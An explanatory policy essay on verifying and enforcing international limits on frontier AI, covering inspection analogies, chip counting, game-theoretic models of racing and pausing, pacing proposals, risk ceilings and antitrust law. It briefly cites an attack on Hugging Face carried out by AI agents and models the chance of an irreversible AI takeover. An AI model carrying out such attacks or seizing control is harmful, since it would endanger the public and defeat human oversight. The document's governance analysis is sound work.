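Port inspections gave countries a way to check ships registered under weak flags. After an earlier tanker disaster, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports. Inspectors could examine the ship itself and detain it, even if its certificates were in order. The authorities also shared their results and came to inspect ships from badly performing flags more often, so shipowners who used those flags began to lose time and money. In recent years Liberia, long a leading flag of convenience, has been on the European ports' list of good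 performers. The inspections did not catch everything. The Erika sank 17 years after they began, and the EU then tightened its rules on ports and classification societies.

A country could test each foreign AI model before allowing its sale, much as ports inspect foreign ships, without having to trust the developer's home regulator. However, a developer can avoid the test by never offering its most dangerous model abroad, and still use the model itself. Ships don't have this option because they have to enter ports to do their job.

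### What inspecting a rival requires

Nuclear inspections show what is needed to check whether a state is cheating. Under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state declares its nuclear material and where it is kept. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. They have to find a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon, so for separated plutonium the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within about a month.

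Inspectors cannot rely only on what a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. In response, the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. An AI inspector would likewise have to look for data centres that a state had not declared.

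Detecting a violation also has to lead to a response. The IAEA can refer one to the UN Security Council, but the members with a veto often disagree about what to do. The agency referred North Korea in February 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for overseeing a race between leading AI states. It mainly checks states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to it. Those five share an interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues argue that powerful states' interests differ more over AI, and that some might use an international inspectorate to study their rivals' best companies. States are believed to have learned technological secrets through the IAEA. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats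 for the most technologically advanced members, as the IAEA does, so that the countries with the most to lose would have a say in how inspections work.

### Verifying a limit on AI development

The most detailed plans for checking compliance with a limit on AI start with chips, because these are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one such plan, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Trager and colleagues suggest a register of chip owners, with a unique number for each chip.

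A small hidden site would matter less than a large one. A secret data centre with 1,000 chips, each carrying out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need about three years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model under the FRONTIER Act. But a hundred such sites working together efficiently could do it in 12 days, so inspectors would need to account for nearly all the chips, not just visit the largest buildings.

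Counting chips does not measure what a country's AI can do. Better training methods let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a spy could steal a finished model that took 100,000 chips to train. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore agree on how many chips each has and still disagree about who is ahead.

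### Why an agreement might have a limited life

Gan argues that growing computing power limits how long a pause can last. His model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close the gap if it secretly restarted.

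At the start of the pause, a secret programme would take 12 months to catch the leader, twice the follower's original lag. It would take longer because the follower made much of its earlier progress by copying the leader's advances, and there is less to copy as it catches up. Two years into the pause, the same programme would take less than six months.

Inspectors then have less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 units from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race, which begins if the other side catches the cheat in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, so cooperating is better once *p* exceeds 32%. Reaching 32% in six months takes about twice as much monitoring as reaching it in 12.

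Each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than 1.5 units for monitoring. The table shows how the cost of monitoring rises.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch the leader | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
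| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 units just before the end of month 19. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until about month 32, but if it were twice as expensive, the countries would never make the agreement. The agreement could last until month 25 if both countries also committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because cooperation would then be safer and therefore more valuable to both. A two-month delay in responding to a detected cheat would cut the limit to less than 11 months.

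Closely matched rivals have even less time. At the start, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement between them would work at the original monitoring cost.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and nobody knows their real values. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. With a 32% detection rate, a cheat has a 68% chance of success, which is too high to reassure most governments.

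The general argument is more convincing than the dates, and it is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. In Gan's model, the remaining time shrinks only because chips accumulate, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement also stopped the growth in computing power. Inspectors would already be counting the chips. But both countries would have to give up some of the growth in their ordinary AI services, which would make the agreement less attractive to join.

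### Where diplomacy stands

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI repeatedly in 2026 but have not announced any system of inspection. Their talks in May ended with nothing signed, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show them how careful the other's developers were.

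President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, but nobody has published what these would require. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

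Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the summit. This makes it harder to persuade China to accept jurisdictional certification, because access to chips is one of the main rewards for joining. If the United States would withhold the chips anyway to preserve its lead, China would gain much less by accepting the standards.

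Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes four guardrails for the compact, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

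The G20 has the right members, but its declarations are not legally binding. The content of the standards is also a problem. UK AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments could agree on inspections and incident reports now, but there is not yet a method known to make such systems safe that they could agree to require.

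Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids binding British companies before their rivals. But if every country waited for an agreement, none would have a working regulator for an international body to certify.

Outside testing is also uneven. UK AISI and its American counterpart have tested some leading American models before release, but there is no well-known case of an independent foreign body doing the same for a leading Chinese model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign researchers can test those models thoroughly, but only after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

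### Would rivals accept inspection?

Inspections can reveal weaknesses as well as violations. A country that shows a rival where its data centres are, and what they contain, may be helping it plan a theft or an attack. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten security. His own model omits this objection because it counts only the financial cost of monitoring. The objection is especially serious for AI, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, while one who saw a missile would still have to build one.

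Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years and continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Later treaties let each side count the warheads on the other's missiles while covers hid their design, so inspectors could check that the other side was keeping to the limits without learning how to build the weapons.

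Inspectors could monitor compliance with an AI agreement by counting chips, checking seals on the machines and measuring a data centre's electricity use, without reading a model's weights. An agreement would be easier to reach because only a few countries lead in AI and they have a lot at stake.

The harder task is to prove what the chips are doing. Unlike a missile, a data centre can change its use within a day, from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model. Ruling that out would require something close to AAL-4, the highest assurance level, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026 even for a company that wanted to be audited.

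## Would certification slow the race or only make it safer?

An enforcer could make developers do more safety work at their current speed, or it could slow them down. Most certification schemes attempt only the first. A developer that needs a certificate before every release can still train its next model while the auditor examines the last one, so the rule may delay products without delaying research. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Illinois's SB 315 ordinarily limits how fast a developer may advance.

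The two aims can also conflict. If better safety work makes a race less dangerous, each developer has less reason to hold back.

### A race between three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which Gan published in November 2026, puts illustrative numbers on these effects. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It works like this:

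1. Three equal developers divide their computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety gets 5%, and each developer chooses how much goes to capability research.
2. More capability research shortens the takeoff period, but less than in proportion, because computing power doubles every six months anyway. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.
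3. Safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Going slowly therefore usually lowers the risk, although it also means more months spent with dangerous systems.
4. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise one of them wins a large prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk. If the three developers decided together, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced this hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer racing the others would require 8.3 points: 0.25 because it has to wait for its money, 0.5 because two thirds of the danger it creates falls on its rivals, and 7.5 because delay hurts its chance of winning the prize.

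The table compares the race with four alternatives. A common limit is a single research share that binds all three developers, set at the level that is best for them together.

| Rule | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| One developer almost stops | 35% at each of its two rivals | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
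| Common limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Raising safety spending fivefold reduces the risk a lot, but developers respond by doing more capability research. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would have been about 46% under the model's formulas, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

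One developer's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common limit does. The White House accord lets every developer choose its own speed. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk by increasing safety work but would not slow the race, even if Congress turned the accord's promises into law.

In the model, the race would also slow without a limit if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so all three would slow to the pace they would keep under the common limit. But real companies publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

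### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then uses the model to calculate how strong competition must be to produce that share, so the model cannot show that real developers are in such a race. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points than when the risk starts at 75%.

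The common limit also requires a very long delay to reduce the risk to 6%. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt at first, and the takeoff period ends within 69 months only because total computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. If developers can delay by only a year, the common limit leaves the risk at 47%, less than seven points below the risk under the safety-spending rule. The case for limiting speed therefore depends heavily on how long the limit could last.

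If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition in the model leads developers to choose a 50% research share, as the model assumes they do. Developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race if competition is as strong as in the main case, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research. The lower limit on risk is a bigger problem for the model, because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%. However, those surveys don't ask specifically about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

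The model also doesn't count revenue from customers. Under the 25% safety rule, developers put everything else into capability research and serve no customers, which no real company could keep up for long. The direction of the model's results is more believable than their size, because a safety requirement leaves the reward for being first in place.

### Letting rivals see one another

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur and end both firms' profits.

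Suppose a firm's profits grow by 60% a year if it races while its rival stands still, and by 20% if both race. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of it. The paper's conditions then give three outcomes:

- **Below 10% risk, both firms race.** Racing together adds 10 points a year to profit growth, compared with keeping level with safety research, and that is worth more than the risk costs.
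- **Between 10% and 30%, either racing or restraint can last.** A firm races if it expects its rival to race anyway. It holds back if it expects its rival to hold back too, and to answer any sprint with one of its own.
- **Above 30%, constant racing cannot last.** Keeping level with safety research costs a firm 30 points of growth against a rival that never slows, but the safety is worth more.

The middle range resembles the problem of trust in the simple two-firm race. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it moves at three quarters of the firms' top speed, the two boundaries fall to 5% and 15%. Ordinary safety work might slow a race in this way, whereas in Gan's model it speeds the race up.

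Restraint is harder if firms hide their best models. A firm can then sprint in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. If firms discount future profits by 25% a year, the longest delay that still allows restraint in the example is:

| Annual risk of disaster | Longest delay before a rival sees a new capability |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 44 months |

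An auditor inside each company could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators such as METR. Besides judging safety, auditors can let each developer know that its rivals have not sped up, which might slow a race without any fines. This would not help in the lowest range of risk, where the firms would rather race even if they could see everything their rivals were doing.

Openness may be more dangerous near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that reliable verification reduces the pressure on a leader whose rival is far behind, because the leader can see that it has time for safety work. But a developer that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system as its last chance. The paper argues for this second effect informally rather than deriving it, but in an older race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing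 rivals' capabilities could also increase the danger.

An auditor could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each developer has kept to an agreed pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals need to know only this to show restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends reducing how much a developer loses if its rival wins the race. Suppose a system costs $100 billion to build and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two developers $1 trillion. By the paper's formula, the loser would need a guaranteed 40% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. The paper also proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. To remove the incentive by itself, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster costs one developer, or $2 trillion here. According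 to the paper, a deposit that large is impossible for the worst disasters, but a smaller one would still encourage some delay.

### Standards that limit speed

Some leaders and employees of frontier companies now want to limit the speed of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said after the attack on Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace.

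The most detailed call from a company's leader came in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could soon do catastrophic damage. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His plan has three steps:

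1. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, so they can check whether companies keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

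AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gets closer to rules that an auditor could check. It offers four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Developers must use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training new models.
- **Minimum shares.** Developers use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, for example, which leaves 5% for capability research.
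- **Older research tools.** Developers may use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate how much risk each developer is creating, and the government requires it to stay below a limit.

The minimum for customers makes the second option a speed limit. In Gan's model, holding every developer to 5% capability research lowers the risk of catastrophe to 40%, even if safety research stays at 5%. The takeoff period then lasts about 33 months.

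Auditors could check computing records, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require developers to publish most of the work they count as safety research. A developer that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors could use. Auditors would also have to watch for disguised training, in which, for example, a supposed customer uses a model to generate training data and sends the data back to the developer.

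### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best option if the government can run it well. Certification would then affect speed, because a developer that couldn't show its next step was safe enough would have to wait. Developers could also get under the ceiling without slowing down, by using a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Fixed shares of computing power don't allow that choice, and they add most of their extra time early in the takeoff period, when it is least valuable.

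In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling cuts this to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three developers. The group calls this risk enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A ceiling on monthly risk also needs a limit on total risk. Three developers that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have a 42% chance of causing a takeover within 18 months and a 60% chance within 30 months. If the ceiling made the takeoff last longer without getting stricter, the added months of risk could cancel much of its benefit.

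The numbers would have to come from outside assessors with access like an employee's, and the government would average their estimates. Nobody has shown that assessors can make such estimates accurately. METR's report on risks across several companies gives no numerical estimates. Developers would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is harder to manipulate because an auditor can check compliance against records.

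A limit on American companies alone could not last long. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies stopped, China would take longer than that to catch up, about a year, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. In Gan's example, a one-year deadline leaves the risk at 47%.

### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

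Critics of the July letter accused the industry of regulatory capture, meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Large developers can spread the cost of an audit over more sales, and a slower race might preserve their lead.

Audit fees alone are unlikely to keep many competitors out. Brundage and colleagues put the starting price of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.2% for one that earns $500 million, roughly the revenue at which Illinois's audit requirement begins. Chips are a bigger obstacle for a newcomer that needs billions of dollars' worth of them.

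Waiting for an auditor could be more harmful. If only a few organisations can do the audits and the largest developers have already hired them, a new company might wait months. A public body that assigned auditors could reserve some of their time for new companies.

Speed limits could do much more to protect incumbents. A new developer with few customers could not use 70% of its computing power to serve them, so the rule would leave most of its chips idle. Regulators could avoid this by applying the limit only to developers at or near the frontier. In the form of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits. A leader might resist such a rule, but the rule would hardly protect incumbents.

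Keeping competitors out might even make the race safer. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. But the model leaves out the higher prices customers might pay and the power two companies would hold. It also points to a better option for regulators, which is a common limit on all developers. Under the model's main assumptions, the number of developers makes no difference once that limit binds them all.

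### Would a joint limit break antitrust law?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly restrict output, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between AI developers to delay new models could look like a restriction on output.

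Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause when a model shows dangerous abilities:

| Design | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Little | There is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable | A court could see a plain restriction on output |
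| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, and all pause if the auditor fails any one's model | Lower, but still present | One developer's failure still cuts its rivals' output |
| A law requires the pause | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A unilateral pause is the legally safest private design but also the least useful, because a developer that pauses alone has no assurance that its rivals will follow. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a joint pause work also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

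Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust law. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not their customers. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of lawsuits and triple damages.

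An independent standard-setter improves the developers' antitrust position. A 1993 law, extended in 2004, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards bodies when they develop standards. Felstead suggests examining whether a shared auditor could qualify. However, the 2004 extension protects the standards body and does not change how the law treats participating companies. They could still face antitrust liability if they used the body's meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they also have some reason to be careful, although their promises do not cover speed.

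The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance could explain when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set thresholds, but considers such a law unlikely in the near term. Without one, lawyers for a developer that wants a joint pause may advise against it.
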